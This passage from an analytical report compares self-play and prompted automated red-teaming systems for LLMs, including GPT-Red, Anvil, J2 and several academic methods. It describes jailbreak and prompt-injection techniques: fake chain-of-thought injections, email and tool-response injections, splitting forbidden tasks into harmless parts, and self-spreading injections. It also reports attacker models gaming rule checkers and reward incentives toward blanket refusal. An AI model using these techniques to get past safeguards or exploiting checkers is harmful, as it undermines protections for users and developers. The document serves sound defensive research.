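where *r̄*ᵢ is the latest reward on that item, *n*ᵢ the number of times the program has replayed it, *N* the number of items in the pool, and *c* a constant. The first term favours the worst failures and the second favours items that have had little practice. Suppose *c* = 0.5 and the pool holds 1,000 attacks. One that still defeats the defender completely after nine replays has a priority of 1.42, while a new one on which the defender earned 0.25 has 2.06, so the new one goes first. After each replay the program updates the reward, and it removes the item once the reward passes a threshold. Removal keeps the pool focused on unsolved cases, but if the defender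 later forgets how to resist a removed attack, only the attacker can bring it back.

After Safety Self-Play training, six outside attack methods, including GCG, PAIR and TAP, succeeded against Qwen2.5 7B between 1.3% and 3.0% of the time. After training with CAT, the embedding-based method, PAIR still succeeded 31.4% of the time. The closest rival, ACE-Safety, did slightly worse than Safety Self-Play on all six attacks, but on Vicuna 7B each method did better on three. These figures don't separate the effect of replay from that of self-play.

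The training data consist of 5,000 harmful goals, and the reward has no penalty for refusing a harmless request. A defender that refused everything would earn the maximum reward, so the low ASRs are hard to interpret without a measurement of over-refusal.

### A judge that also learns

In TriPlay-RL, Tan and colleagues train an attacker, a defender and a judge by updating them in turn. They argue that a fixed judge can't guide training reliably for long, because what counts as harmful depends on context, and the attacker and defender keep changing.

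The attacker earns reward for succeeding against several models, including some from other families, and for keeping the original meaning. It loses reward if a new attack resembles those in a pool of earlier successes, in wording or meaning. This penalty encourages the attacker to find new attacks, whereas Safety Self-Play uses old attacks to give the model more practice.

The judge sorts the defender's answers into three classes, with rewards of −1 for unsafe answers, 0 for simple refusals and 1 for safe and helpful answers. This discourages blanket refusal even though the training data contains no harmless requests. It may also encourage the defender to take risks, because if an attempt at a helpful answer has probability *p* of turning out unsafe, its expected reward is 1 − 2*p*, which is higher than the 0 for refusing whenever *p* is below one half.

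To train the judge, several other models vote on whether each answer is safe, and others then assess whether it is useful. The judge learns to reproduce these labels on the latest attacks and answers, so it can keep up with new kinds of answer. But it also learns any mistake that most of the voters share. Its accuracy rose steadily on a test of 3,000 examples. But Tan and colleagues kept only examples on which two labelling methods agreed, which removes many of the ambiguous answers that a judge is most likely to get wrong.

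The attackers and defenders started as Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. After 16 rounds of training, the 14B attacker's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 21.8% to 67.8% against Qwen3 8B and from 13% to 32% against a DeepSeek model of similar size. The ASR against the 14B defender fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreaks, and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench, a broader safety test. The defender's scores on four tests of reasoning, coding and instruction-following changed by less than one point, but such tests don't detect over-refusal.

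### Comparing the systems

The reported ASRs can't be used to rank the four systems, because different teams got very different results from the same attack. Before any new training, PAIR's success rate on Qwen2.5 7B was 45.0% according to Paulus and colleagues, 44.4% according to Wen and colleagues, and 80.4% according to Wang and colleagues. For DAN, the figures were 36.3%, 32.7% and 92.4%. Safety Self-Play's 2.4% under PAIR is therefore not comparable with AdvGame's 7.2%. TriPlay-RL used a newer family of models, so its results are even less comparable with the others.

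AdvGame and MAGIC can be roughly compared because both teams tested the released 7B version of Self-RedTeam and got similar results. TAP succeeded against it 40.3% of the time in one set of tests and 40.0% in the other. TAP's success rate was 10.0% against AdvGame and 35.6% against MAGIC, and the gap under PAIR was also large. AdvGame therefore seems to resist readable adaptive attacks better. However, the teams used different judges and attack settings. On plain HarmBench requests, the original model's ASR was 11.9% in Paulus and colleagues' tests but about 25% in Wen and colleagues'.

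Attack settings can make a test too easy for the defender. Wen and colleagues limited GCG to 50 search steps, and PAIR and TAP to three rounds. Against their 7B defender, GCG succeeded 11.3% of the time, less often than the unaltered requests did.

AdvGame, MAGIC and Safety Self-Play were all tested against attack methods not used in their training, but each system's developers chose and ran those tests. Paulus and colleagues and Wen and colleagues also tested their finished defenders against the attackers they had trained, which had ASRs of about 9% to 11%. The defenders had already practised against these attackers during training. Neither team trained a new attacker against a finished defender.

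## GPT-Red and self-play at frontier scale

Self-RedTeam and the four systems that followed it trained models of at most 14 billion parameters, mostly to resist jailbreaks in chat. In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacker trained through self-play with much larger models and mainly for prompt injection. It began as a copy of GPT-5.5, then the company's best model. Its training took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest safety training run ever documented. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, the flagship model it also released in July.

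### Turning ordinary tasks into attack environments

In reinforcement learning, an environment is a task together with the program that runs it and scores the result. OpenAI already had a large stock of environments for teaching its models useful work, and Wallace and colleagues converted many of them into attack scenarios instead of writing scenarios from scratch. For example, an agent's task might be to summarise the day's email. The program pauses when the agent opens a particular message and lets the attacker rewrite that message, perhaps to make the agent send a stored password to an outside address. Each new task that developers add therefore also gives the attacker new places to attack, and the defender practises in the settings where people will use it.

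The text environments cover web browsing, services such as Gmail and Google Calendar, coding, and functions that outside developers define for their own products. In other environments, the attacker must submit an image, such as a banner advertisement or a scanned receipt with an instruction written on it. If the image replaces a document that the agent needs, it must keep the facts the user asked for. For direct injections, a system or developer message sets rules that a short program can check, such as never revealing a PIN, and the attacker writes a lower-priority message.

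In the agent tasks, the attacker may change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it is replacing, but it can't edit files such as the one where the user keeps standing instructions for the agent. These limits match those on a real outsider, who can send an email but can't alter the program that displays it. Without them, the attacker could earn reward by editing parts of the task that no real intruder could reach, and the defender would learn to resist attacks it will never meet.

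A training step works as follows:

1. The program picks a task, a defender, the place where the attack will go, and a goal for the attacker.
2. The attacker drafts an attack, saves it as a file in its own workspace, and sends it to the defender through a query tool. The tool inserts the draft, runs the defender from that point, and returns what the defender did, often with its token probabilities and comments from a judge.
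3. The attacker revises the draft and tries again, within a limited number of queries, then submits a final attack.
4. A mixture of ordinary code and language models checks that the attack obeys the rules. It may have to fit the format of a tool response, for instance, or stay under a length limit. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The program discards the practice runs, inserts the final attack and runs the defender again.
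6. It scores the attacker and the defender, and the training algorithm updates both.

The practice runs don't count, and an attack that worked once by luck will often fail in a run that does. This gives the attacker an incentive to look for attacks that work reliably.

The attacker can also write programs in its workspace, which makes its search more efficient. In one case it generated several variants of an attack, ran each five times, and counted the successes before choosing what to submit. In another it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers. Training improved how GPT-Red used the tool. It succeeded more often than an untrained GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries, and it tended to make more queries.

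### Separate rewards

In the agent tasks, the attacker earns reward if a valid attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns reward if it ignores the planted instruction and finishes the user's task. If the agent in the email example notices the attack and gives up, neither earns reward, so the game is not zero-sum. An attacker gains nothing by merely confusing the agent, which avoids the problem with opposite rewards that Paulus and colleagues raised.

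For direct injections, the attacker's and defender's rewards are often exact opposites. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker is trained to raise that score and the defender to lower it, by refusing or giving a safe answer. A flat refusal would minimize the score, so any protection against over-refusal has to come from other parts of the training. Wallace and colleagues added two filters to stop the attacker from cheating. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only request something like a translation of it. The other rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

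Attackers could still cheat in the direct injections. One got the defender to reply in Chinese, which the checking program counted as breaking a rule against symbols and pictograms. Another asked for a data structure with at least 50 nested levels, so that the defender would miscount the brackets and break a formatting rule. Neither defender had accepted a false claim of authority, so the failure rates for direct injections include some failures caused by ambiguous rules and ordinary mistakes, which no amount of respect for the system prompt would prevent.

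### What the self-play experiments found

The controlled comparison by Wallace and colleagues, described earlier, used only direct injections, and its self-play attacker started from an internal model without refusal training. The defender trained against this attacker became more robust than defenders trained against frozen attackers, with or without query access.

This is good evidence that training a defender against a trained attacker works better than training it against an untrained one, but weaker evidence for self-play in particular. Both frozen attackers were ordinary models that were only instructed to attack. The self-play attacker was trained to attack and also kept adapting, and either advantage could explain the result. Separating them requires an attacker that is trained first and then frozen. MAGIC ran that control on a 7-billion-parameter model and found that most of the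 benefit of letting the attacker keep learning was that the defender answered more harmless requests.

During training, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose as it found a new approach and fell as the defender learned to resist it. Simple attacks that claimed to override earlier instructions appeared early, and more complex ones, including the fake chain of thought, appeared later. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes for itself before it answers. The attack plants text that imitates this reasoning, so the defender treats the attacker's conclusion as one it has already reached. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, Chris Choquette-Choo, one of the researchers, compared the attack to telling someone that 1+1=3 and that they have already checked it.

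Wallace and colleagues also saved copies of both players throughout a run and matched them against each other. Later attackers did better against nearly every saved defender, old or new. On the task they tested, the attacker kept the tricks that beat earlier defenders, whereas one that only cycled, as in the small game described earlier, would lose them.

Attackers trained against defenders that did not learn beat mainly the defender they had trained against, did worse against others, and were more likely to suffer mode collapse. The researchers mention this result without publishing the data, so the size of the effect is unknown, but it agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that an attacker facing a fixed defender used one tactic in most of its attacks.

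A learning defender was not enough to keep the attacks varied. In preliminary self-play runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The remedy was to use many defenders, including some that were highly robust to different kinds of attack, so that no single trick would beat them all.

To demonstrate the remedy, the researchers trained an attacker against nine defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Many worked on only some of them, which suggests that the attacker had learned to find each defender's weaknesses. All nine defenders were frozen, so the attacks varied because there were many opponents, not because the opponents were learning. A developer with a collection of different models might therefore get much of the benefit without self-play. But a model may learn little from an attack tailored to another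 model's weakness.

### How strong the attacker is

The main test used scenarios from a public competition in late 2025, in which people wrote indirect prompt injections to attack agents. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios internally, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of them, and the human contestants found one in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

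The comparison with GPT-5.5 shows that training accounts for only part of that gap. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without querying the defender, it did about as well as the contestants. With the query tool it did much better, and GPT-Red did better still. The tool may also have given both models information a contestant would not normally see, such as token probabilities. Wallace and colleagues warn that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios and kinds of attack that it would miss.

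A second test measured persistence. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each attacked a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini in ten held-out scenarios, trying to make it leak data. They could move between scenarios and apply what they learned in one to the next. Over three runs each, they made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

The vending-machine test came closest to a real attack. Andon Labs, a company that tests how well agents do practical jobs, had built the agent that ran the machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red got a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on, then sent its attack to the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals. The agent made the price cut described earlier, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses,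 and new safeguards are being tested. The attacks evidently carried over from simulation to a working system, but the test covered only one agent, and the simulation closely resembled it. An outsider would usually have to build such a simulation first.

OpenAI's researchers also say that GPT-Red discovered attacks nobody had seen, and their leading example is the fake chain of thought. A separate team then told MIT Technology Review that it had found a very similar attack at about the same time, for a competition that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red found its version before the other team first wrote about theirs, and it has added an acknowledgement to its paper. Whoever was first, people found the attack too, so GPT-Red's clearer advantage may be in refining attacks. Dylan Hunn, another of its creators, calls it extremely persistent in working out the most effective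 version of an attack, and OpenAI sometimes gives it an attack that a person discovered and asks for all the variations.

In *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, Cross (2026) reports OpenAI's September disclosure that GPT-Red had found injections that spread like a computer worm, because agents copied them into their own emails and files. The injections spread only in simulation, and OpenAI plans to train future models to resist them. If the account is accurate, GPT-Red has found a danger that arises among several agents and that a test of one agent and one message would miss.

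GPT-Red is weaker at attacks that develop over a long conversation and those that use images, both of which played a smaller part in its training. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that the results look very promising but human expertise will still matter. She added that it would help to know where human testing is most needed.

### How GPT-5.6 used the attacks

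GPT-Red trained against a collection of OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. In the abstract, Wallace and colleagues describe these opponents as training at the same time as GPT-Red, but they don't specify which ones kept learning in the full run. GPT-5.6 was not one of the opponents. OpenAI generated the injections for GPT-5.6's training after GPT-Red had finished training.

So although GPT-Red was trained through self-play, GPT-5.6 learned from it only after its training was finished. This is closer to the first design in this report, in which a developer trains an attacker and then trains a defender on the attacks it finds. The controlled comparison didn't test that design, because its frozen attackers had never been trained to attack. It therefore can't show how much GPT-5.6 gained from GPT-Red, or whether GPT-5.6 would have become more robust by playing against an attacker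 that was still learning.

Over several releases, the process does resemble slow self-play. Earlier versions of GPT-Red supplied attacks for each production model since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. Each new model can be an opponent for the next attacker. Wallace and colleagues expect this cycle to keep improving both attackers and defenders. But a round takes months, and between rounds the released model faces attackers who can keep adapting to it.

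### How robust GPT-5.6 became

The table lists the main results. All the tests are OpenAI's own, although the human attacks came from the public competition.

| Test | Attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks and domains | GPT-Red's strongest attacks, one unseen dataset for each kind of task, and all coding tasks | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89%, depending on the set |
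| Held-out exercise | New attacks by GPT-Red, with queries, in the competition scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Human attacks | Injections that people wrote for the competition, sent again | None succeeded, after a person corrected one grading error |
| Fake chain of thought | Attacks from an attacker that specialised in them | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Direct injections | GPT-Red's attacks in held-out environments | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |

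The first two rows seem to conflict, since some sets of held-out attacks may have succeeded nearly half the time while new attacks almost always failed. Selection probably explains much of the difference, because attacks that have worked before are harder to resist than an average new attempt. For one of the held-out sets, the researchers measured how often each attack worked on a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. OpenAI gave MIT Technology Review a similar figure for some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks. More than 90% of them worked on GPT-5, and fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6.

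The coding tasks are the hardest test of generalisation in the first row, because the researchers kept the whole domain out of GPT-5.6's injection training. The model's resistance on these tasks suggests that it learned something more general than a list of tricks. But GPT-Red wrote these attacks too, so they are weaker evidence of resistance to attackers that use different methods.

The second row's 84% and under 4% measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. The 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1, and the newer figure is the share of individual attempts that beat GPT-5.6. TechRepublic gives the average for OpenAI's indirect tests as 3.77%. If attempts at a scenario were independent, the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts succeeds could be from 3.77% to about 32%, depending on how much the scenarios vary in difficulty. The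 Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that a rate of this size still lets a sizable number of attacks through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. However, the exercise left out the other safeguards in OpenAI's products, so real attackers should do worse.

The perfect score against human attacks is less impressive than it looks, because these were static attacks written for earlier models and nobody in this test was adapting to GPT-5.6. The fake chain-of-thought result shows that once an attacker had found a class of attack that almost always worked, training nearly eliminated it. That supports finding failures automatically, but it doesn't show how GPT-5.6 would respond to a class of attack that GPT-Red has never found.

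### How much of the gain came from GPT-Red

Much else changed between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, including the models' general abilities and the rest of their safety training. Wallace and colleagues don't report results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so they can't say how much of the improvement those attacks caused.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how hard it is to work this out from successive releases. It reports the share of known injections each model resisted. Connectors are links to outside services such as email.

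| Model | Connectors | Search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

Most of the improvement on connectors came with GPT-5.2. GPT-Red's predecessors may have caused it if OpenAI began using them with that model, as the paper says, but not if it began with GPT-5.3, as its announcement says. The later improvement on search and function calls could have come from stronger attackers producing stronger defenders, or from general progress.

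Results from the two smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, make greater ability a less likely explanation. In the indirect tests that TechRepublic reported, 3.32% of attacks succeeded against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, both slightly below the 3.77% for Sol, the largest model. If resistance came mainly from general ability, Sol should have done best. The controlled experiment also gives direct evidence that attack training helps, though it used a smaller model and direct injections. Together these results make it likely that GPT-Red contributed substantially, but nobody has measured how much.

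The benefit may also depend on how long the model reasons. Wallace and colleagues tested all models at roughly a high reasoning setting. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna for ChatGPT and tested them at their lowest settings, which most users get. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the new versions resist known injections about as well as earlier models that also answer quickly. Those earlier models may already have scored close to the maximum, leaving no room for a gain. If they hadn't, some of the benefit may require longer reasoning.

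OpenAI says in its announcement that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that it checked for over-refusal with dedicated tests, but it gives no scores. It did report figures for an earlier, smaller run, in which it trained GPT-5 Mini on instruction-ranking tasks like those in the controlled experiment. The model's score rose from 0.79 to 1.00 on one over-refusal test, where 1 is best, and fell from 0.91 to 0.90 on another. Its accuracy on hard science questions stayed at 0.83, but its win rate in chat comparisons with an older model, o1, fell from 0.71 to 0.66. This kind of training can therefore improve robustness without increasing refusals and still make a model slightly worse to talk to.

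### Jailbreaks

None of the main gains concern jailbreaks. OpenAI tested the GPT-5.6 models with difficult jailbreaks that adapt over several turns of conversation, without the guards that normally screen the models' outputs. GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as its recent predecessors, particularly GPT-5.5. OpenAI considers the test provisional because it is still changing the design. Still, we would expect this result if resistance to injections doesn't carry over to jailbreaks and GPT-Red had little training on jailbreaks. GPT-Red is also weakest at the kind of attack used in this test, so the lack of progress doesn't show that the method would fail with more training.

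Outside testers had more success with jailbreaks than one might expect from OpenAI's results on injections. They attacked the whole system, including its guards, in search of universal jailbreaks. OpenAI had first run its own automated search, which used reinforcement learning among other methods and took the equivalent of over 700,000 A100 GPU hours. The best jailbreak from that search hardly reduced the model's ability on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With it, the model initially solved 10.0% of the tasks despite the guards, and none after OpenAI strengthened the system.

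The UK AI Security Institute nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its tests, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as discovering vulnerabilities, apparently without loss of ability. The testers had help that a real attacker would lack, including the exact wording of the policy and the guard model's reasoning. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak they reported before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

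## Whether an attacker needs special training

Training GPT-Red took a great deal of computation, but GPT-5.5, the general model it started from, already did much better than human contestants when it could query the defender. If a capable general model with tools, feedback and time can find most of the attacks that a trained attacker finds, a developer could run longer searches instead of training an attacker. Each new general model would also be a better attacker without any attack training.

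Researchers who train attackers can reply that some goals, like those that Burzyński and colleagues chose for their tests, may be too hard for an untrained attacker. They can also reply that a general model that needs thousands of messages to find one jailbreak is too slow to produce the many attacks a training run needs.

### An attacker made by persuasion

*Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, published in February 2025 by Kritz, Robinson and colleagues at Scale AI, was an early demonstration that prompting can turn a safety-trained model into an attacker. A person persuades the model to help attack other models, and its parameters never change. The persuaded model, called a J2 attacker, plans an attack using a strategy borrowed from human testers, talks to the defender, reviews what went wrong and tries again with its earlier failures still in its context.

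Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this role achieved 93% of its HarmBench goals against GPT-4o, and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 91%, which shows that a strong enough model can be a good attacker without any change to its weights. Jailbreak-R1, the trained attacker from Guo and colleagues, achieved 62% on the same benchmark against the same defender. This gap doesn't show that prompting is better than training, because Jailbreak-R1 has only 7 billion parameters and J2 could try again after a failure.

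### Ability relative to the defender

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker's general ability matters. The researchers tested more than 500 attacker-defender pairs, using attack methods that imitate human testers. They fine-tuned open models to remove their refusals, but didn't train them to attack.

They measured ability by the share of questions a model gets right on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. If *m*_A and *m*_D are the scores of attacker and defender, the capability gap is

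$$\delta=\operatorname{logit}(m_A)-\operatorname{logit}(m_D),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(m)=\ln\frac{m}{1-m}.$$

For each defender, they then fitted a straight line to the results of all its attackers:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR})=k\,\delta+b.$$

The constant *b* sets the ASR when the two models are equally able, and *k* sets how quickly it changes as the gap between them grows. With illustrative values of *k* = 2 and *b* = 0, an attacker that scores 75% succeeds half the time against a defender that also scores 75%. Against the same defender, an attacker that scores 50% succeeds 10% of the time, and one that scores 90% succeeds 90% of the time.

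Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models were better attackers, and that attacks succeeded much less often once the defender was more capable than the attacker. They therefore predict that an attacker whose ability stays fixed, such as a person, will become less effective as defenders improve, and that every new, more capable open model will make the systems already in use easier to attack.

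The second prediction has better support. Only the attacker changes within each fit, so the slope is good evidence that general ability helps. Predicting that people will fall behind requires comparing different defenders, and the more able ones are usually newer and have had more safety training, which could also explain their resistance. Small errors in the test also make the measure of ability less reliable for the strongest models, because two points on MMLU-Pro change the logit by 0.08 at a score of 50% but by about 0.25 at 90%.

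Attack training could still be useful under this relation, because it could raise *b* or *k*. GPT-Red, for example, did better than GPT-5.5 with the same query tool, although the two presumably had similar general ability. The formula suggests a way to measure that advantage. In the example above, suppose training lifts an attacker's success rate from 50% to 73%. An untrained model would need to score about 83% instead of 75% to do equally well against the same defender. The advantage from training then lasts until such a model arrives, which could be soon.

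### Anvil

The best evidence for using general models as attackers comes from Anthropic. The company runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders who find serious jailbreaks. It set a goal of building a method, probably an automated one, that would outperform the combined contributions of the bounty's hundreds of participants. In October 2026 it declared the goal met, ahead of its January 2027 target. In mid-November it published details of a system called Anvil, which the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026) describes in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞*.

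Anvil runs many independent Claude sessions at once, each attacking a model and its guards. Researchers can give the sessions opening strategies, such as spreading a request over several turns. Claude then reads each reply, revises its approach and tries again. In cybersecurity tests, Claude mostly split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts or reworded a single request until the guard let it through.

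Tools seem to matter a great deal. Anthropic's previous automated attacker could rewind a conversation and try a different turn, but it lacked Anvil's tools for probing the guard's scores and exploring complex strategies. With a similar budget, it completed 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anvil completed 118. Some of the gain may have come from a stronger Claude model, since Anvil generally succeeded more often when it ran on a more capable model, as Panfilov and colleagues would predict.

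智东西 attributes Anvil's performance mainly to Claude's own reasoning and skill as an agent, but doesn't report whether the Claude models practised attacks during training. Anvil is good evidence that a strong model with good tools can find serious jailbreaks. It is weaker evidence that attack training is unnecessary, because Claude may already have had some, and because Anthropic's published comparisons are with people and an older system, not with a trained attacker like GPT-Red.

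### The comparisons with people

The table gives the main results. The last two rows concern Claude's chain of thought, which Anthropic hides from users and protects with a guard.

| Test | People | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biology: 8 questions, each against 3 generations of guards | Best submission for each of the 24 combinations | More severe jailbreak in 23, equal in 1 |
| Cybersecurity: 6 tasks on each of 4 model endpoints | Reported success in 11 of the 22 combinations they tried | Success in all 24 |
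| Hidden reasoning: requests before the first substantial leak | About 102,200 | 435 |
| Hidden reasoning: total requests | About 2.04 million | About 132,000 |

In biology, Anvil needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months. In one bounty, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of the eight questions. Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average after the same number of requests, so its advantage did not come only from making more attempts. However, the 24 combinations reuse eight questions, and a strategy that works for one question or guard is likely to work for another, so they amount to fewer than 24 independent tests.

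The people still found strategies that Anvil missed. Anthropic sampled both sides' attacks and had Claude sort them into 54 kinds of strategy. Both sides had used 30, only the people had used 18, and only Anvil had used 6. A developer that had replaced its bounty with Anvil would therefore have missed a third of the strategies. Anvil had the higher average score on 21 of the 30 shared strategies. The strategies only people used had a median score of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for those only Anvil used. Anvil's advantage came more from carrying out strategies well than from using a wide range of them, much like GPT-Red's persistence in refining attacks.

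The size of the lead in cybersecurity depends on what counts as a success. Anthropic required the guarded model to carry out every step of the attack itself. In 9 of the 11 successes that the outside experts reported, a less protected model had helped to write or run the code, so at most two count under Anthropic's rule. The rule is reasonable for testing one model's guards, but a criminal would be just as willing to use code from another model.

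The most widely repeated comparison, 435 requests for Anvil's first success against about 102,200 for the people's, has nothing to do with biology and is less precise than it looks, because the wait for a first success depends heavily on luck. If each side had a constant, independent chance of success per request, a measured ratio of 235 would fit a true advantage of about 12 to about 4,500 times (a 90% interval). A better figure is that by about 102,200 requests, when the people found their first substantial leak, Anvil had found successful attacks on at least 38 of 76 tasks. Anvil's worst leaks were about as severe as the people's.

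These results fit the prediction that people will fall behind. So does another test, in which two expert teams found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5 in over 225 hours and 42,000 requests. But the UK AI Security Institute's testers kept finding universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. They could read the guard's reasoning, and an attacker's knowledge of a defence may matter as much as the attacker's skill.

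### What Anthropic does with the attacks

Anthropic uses Anvil to compare versions of a guard before releasing them. It assembled 79 sessions to test the guard that protects Claude's hidden reasoning, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. These sessions take about three hours and rank the versions in the same order as a day-long run. Over successive versions of the guard, the number of requests Anvil needed before half its sessions produced a substantial leak rose from 2,631 to 9,003 on Opus 5.5, and from 1,254 to 3,764 on Fable 5.1.

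When Anthropic replayed a fixed set of attacks, the share that the guard missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. By that measure the guard improved nearly 80-fold, but an attacker that adapts needed only about three times as many requests. In real traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract the reasoning fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5 and from 33.8% to 0% on Fable 5.1. Anthropic was making other improvements at the same time, so it doesn't credit the whole change to Anvil.

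Guards can be useful even when Anvil eventually beats them. In the cybersecurity tests, they increased the number of messages an attack needed by up to 28 times, and most tasks took between 1,000 and 10,000 messages. An outsider who sends that many suspicious messages gives the developer many chances to notice the attack and close the account.

### A fair test

Measuring what attack training adds would require running a trained attacker and the general model it came from against the same defenders, with the same tools, number of queries and information. If Anvil can probe a guard's scores and a human contestant can't, part of any difference in their results comes from that access. The GPT-Red comparison comes closest to this design. Training helped there, but the comparison covered only prompt injection, and OpenAI ran it.

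One judge would have to grade every attack without knowing who wrote it. This is hard because, as Anthropic acknowledges, there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic itself judged Anvil's findings more substantial overall than the bounty's, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) notes that nobody had independently validated the result.

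Equal queries are not equal compute, since one attacker may think much longer before each message, and training has its own cost. Suppose training costs *T*, and finding a jailbreak then costs *c*_t, compared with *c*_p for a prompted attacker. Training saves money only if the developer needs more than

$$\frac{T}{c_p-c_t}$$

jailbreaks. An attacker that costs $200 to train, like one of Burzyński and colleagues', and cuts the cost of a jailbreak from $3 to $1 would pay for itself after 100 of them. A developer who wants a few severe jailbreaks before a release may never reach that number, while one who is generating training data will pass it quickly. The two sides may therefore both be right, about different uses.

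### Withholding or releasing attackers

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal. Liu and colleagues released their code and a trained Self-RedTeam model. The same weights are used for both attack and defense, so anyone who downloads the defender also gets the attacker. Kritz and colleagues published J2's method but not the exact prompts.

The main argument for withholding a strong attacker model is that nobody can recall it once it is published. A developer can fix a single jailbreak, but a strong attacker keeps producing new ones, including against products whose makers have far fewer resources than OpenAI. An outsider with a copy of GPT-Red might be able to do to other companies' agents what GPT-Red did to the office vending agent. Withholding the attacker also gives its developer time to train the next defender before anyone else has an equally good attacker.

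This argument is weaker for the attackers that academics release. In La Malfa and colleagues' tests, for example, the larger Self-RedTeam attacker seldom succeeded even against a model with no extra training. Publishing such a weak attacker adds little danger. Releasing this one also let other teams check Liu and colleagues' results, and those checks revealed the disagreements over Self-RedTeam's resistance.

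The main argument for open testing is that nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can check GPT-Red or Anvil in the same way. Developers choose the defenders, the budget and the judge, and they have a commercial interest in the result. The 18 strategies that only people used suggest that an internal attacker may also share its developer's blind spots. Smaller companies have a more practical reason to want strong attackers, since they need to test their own agents and can't afford to train a model like GPT-Red.

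If prompted models are enough, withholding a trained attacker protects much less, because others can build an attacker by prompting any sufficiently capable model. Anthropic already reasons this way about ordinary software flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that in November 2026 the company cut the time vendors get to fix serious flaws before it publishes them from 90 days to 30, reasoning that bugs one model could find were increasingly likely to be found by another. The same reasoning about rediscovery applies to jailbreaks, but publishing them early would be riskier because a developer usually can't remove a whole class of them with one patch.

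The general model must also be willing to attack, however. When Anthropic left the attacking model's own safeguards on, they blocked up to 97% of Anvil's sessions, most of them at the first request. A developer may therefore most need to restrict access to a strong model without safeguards. Refusal training alone is not enough, because J2 shows that a person can talk the model out of refusing. Anyone can run an open model without safeguards, so the capability-gap relation predicts that the danger to a deployed system will depend on how capable the best open models are relative to it.

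The same safeguards would stop an honest researcher who tried to reproduce Anvil with the public version of Claude. So if prompted models suffice, open testing depends more on giving outside testers access to models without these safeguards than on publishing attackers. Anthropic already gives the US and UK government institutes such access, and reports that the institutes' testers built an automated system that refined a weak jailbreak into a universal one. Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators, with deeper access than outside testers usually get. These evaluators could test Anvil and a trained attacker under the same conditions without either company releasing anything.

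## Whether trained robustness holds against new attackers

A strong attacker, whether trained or prompted, helps a developer only if the defender learns something from it that also works against other attackers. Sceptics think adversarial training teaches a model to resist only the attacks it saw and close variants, so a determined attacker will find another that works. Proponents reply that early training sets were small and their attacks weak. They argue that if the attacks are strong, varied and numerous enough, it will be easier for a model to learn a general rule, such as that it shouldn't take orders from an email, than to memorise thousands of tricks.

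A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is consistent with either view. Suppose one in every 10,000 phrasings of a request still gets past the defender. A test of 1,000 random phrasings would miss all of the working ones about 90% of the time, and the defender would look perfect. But an attacker who can tell which attempts came close can build on them, and may find a working phrasing much sooner.

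Whether trained robustness holds also depends on what is new about the attack. For example, a defender may have learned to refuse when a user asks for an insult about a named colleague, written as a line in a play.

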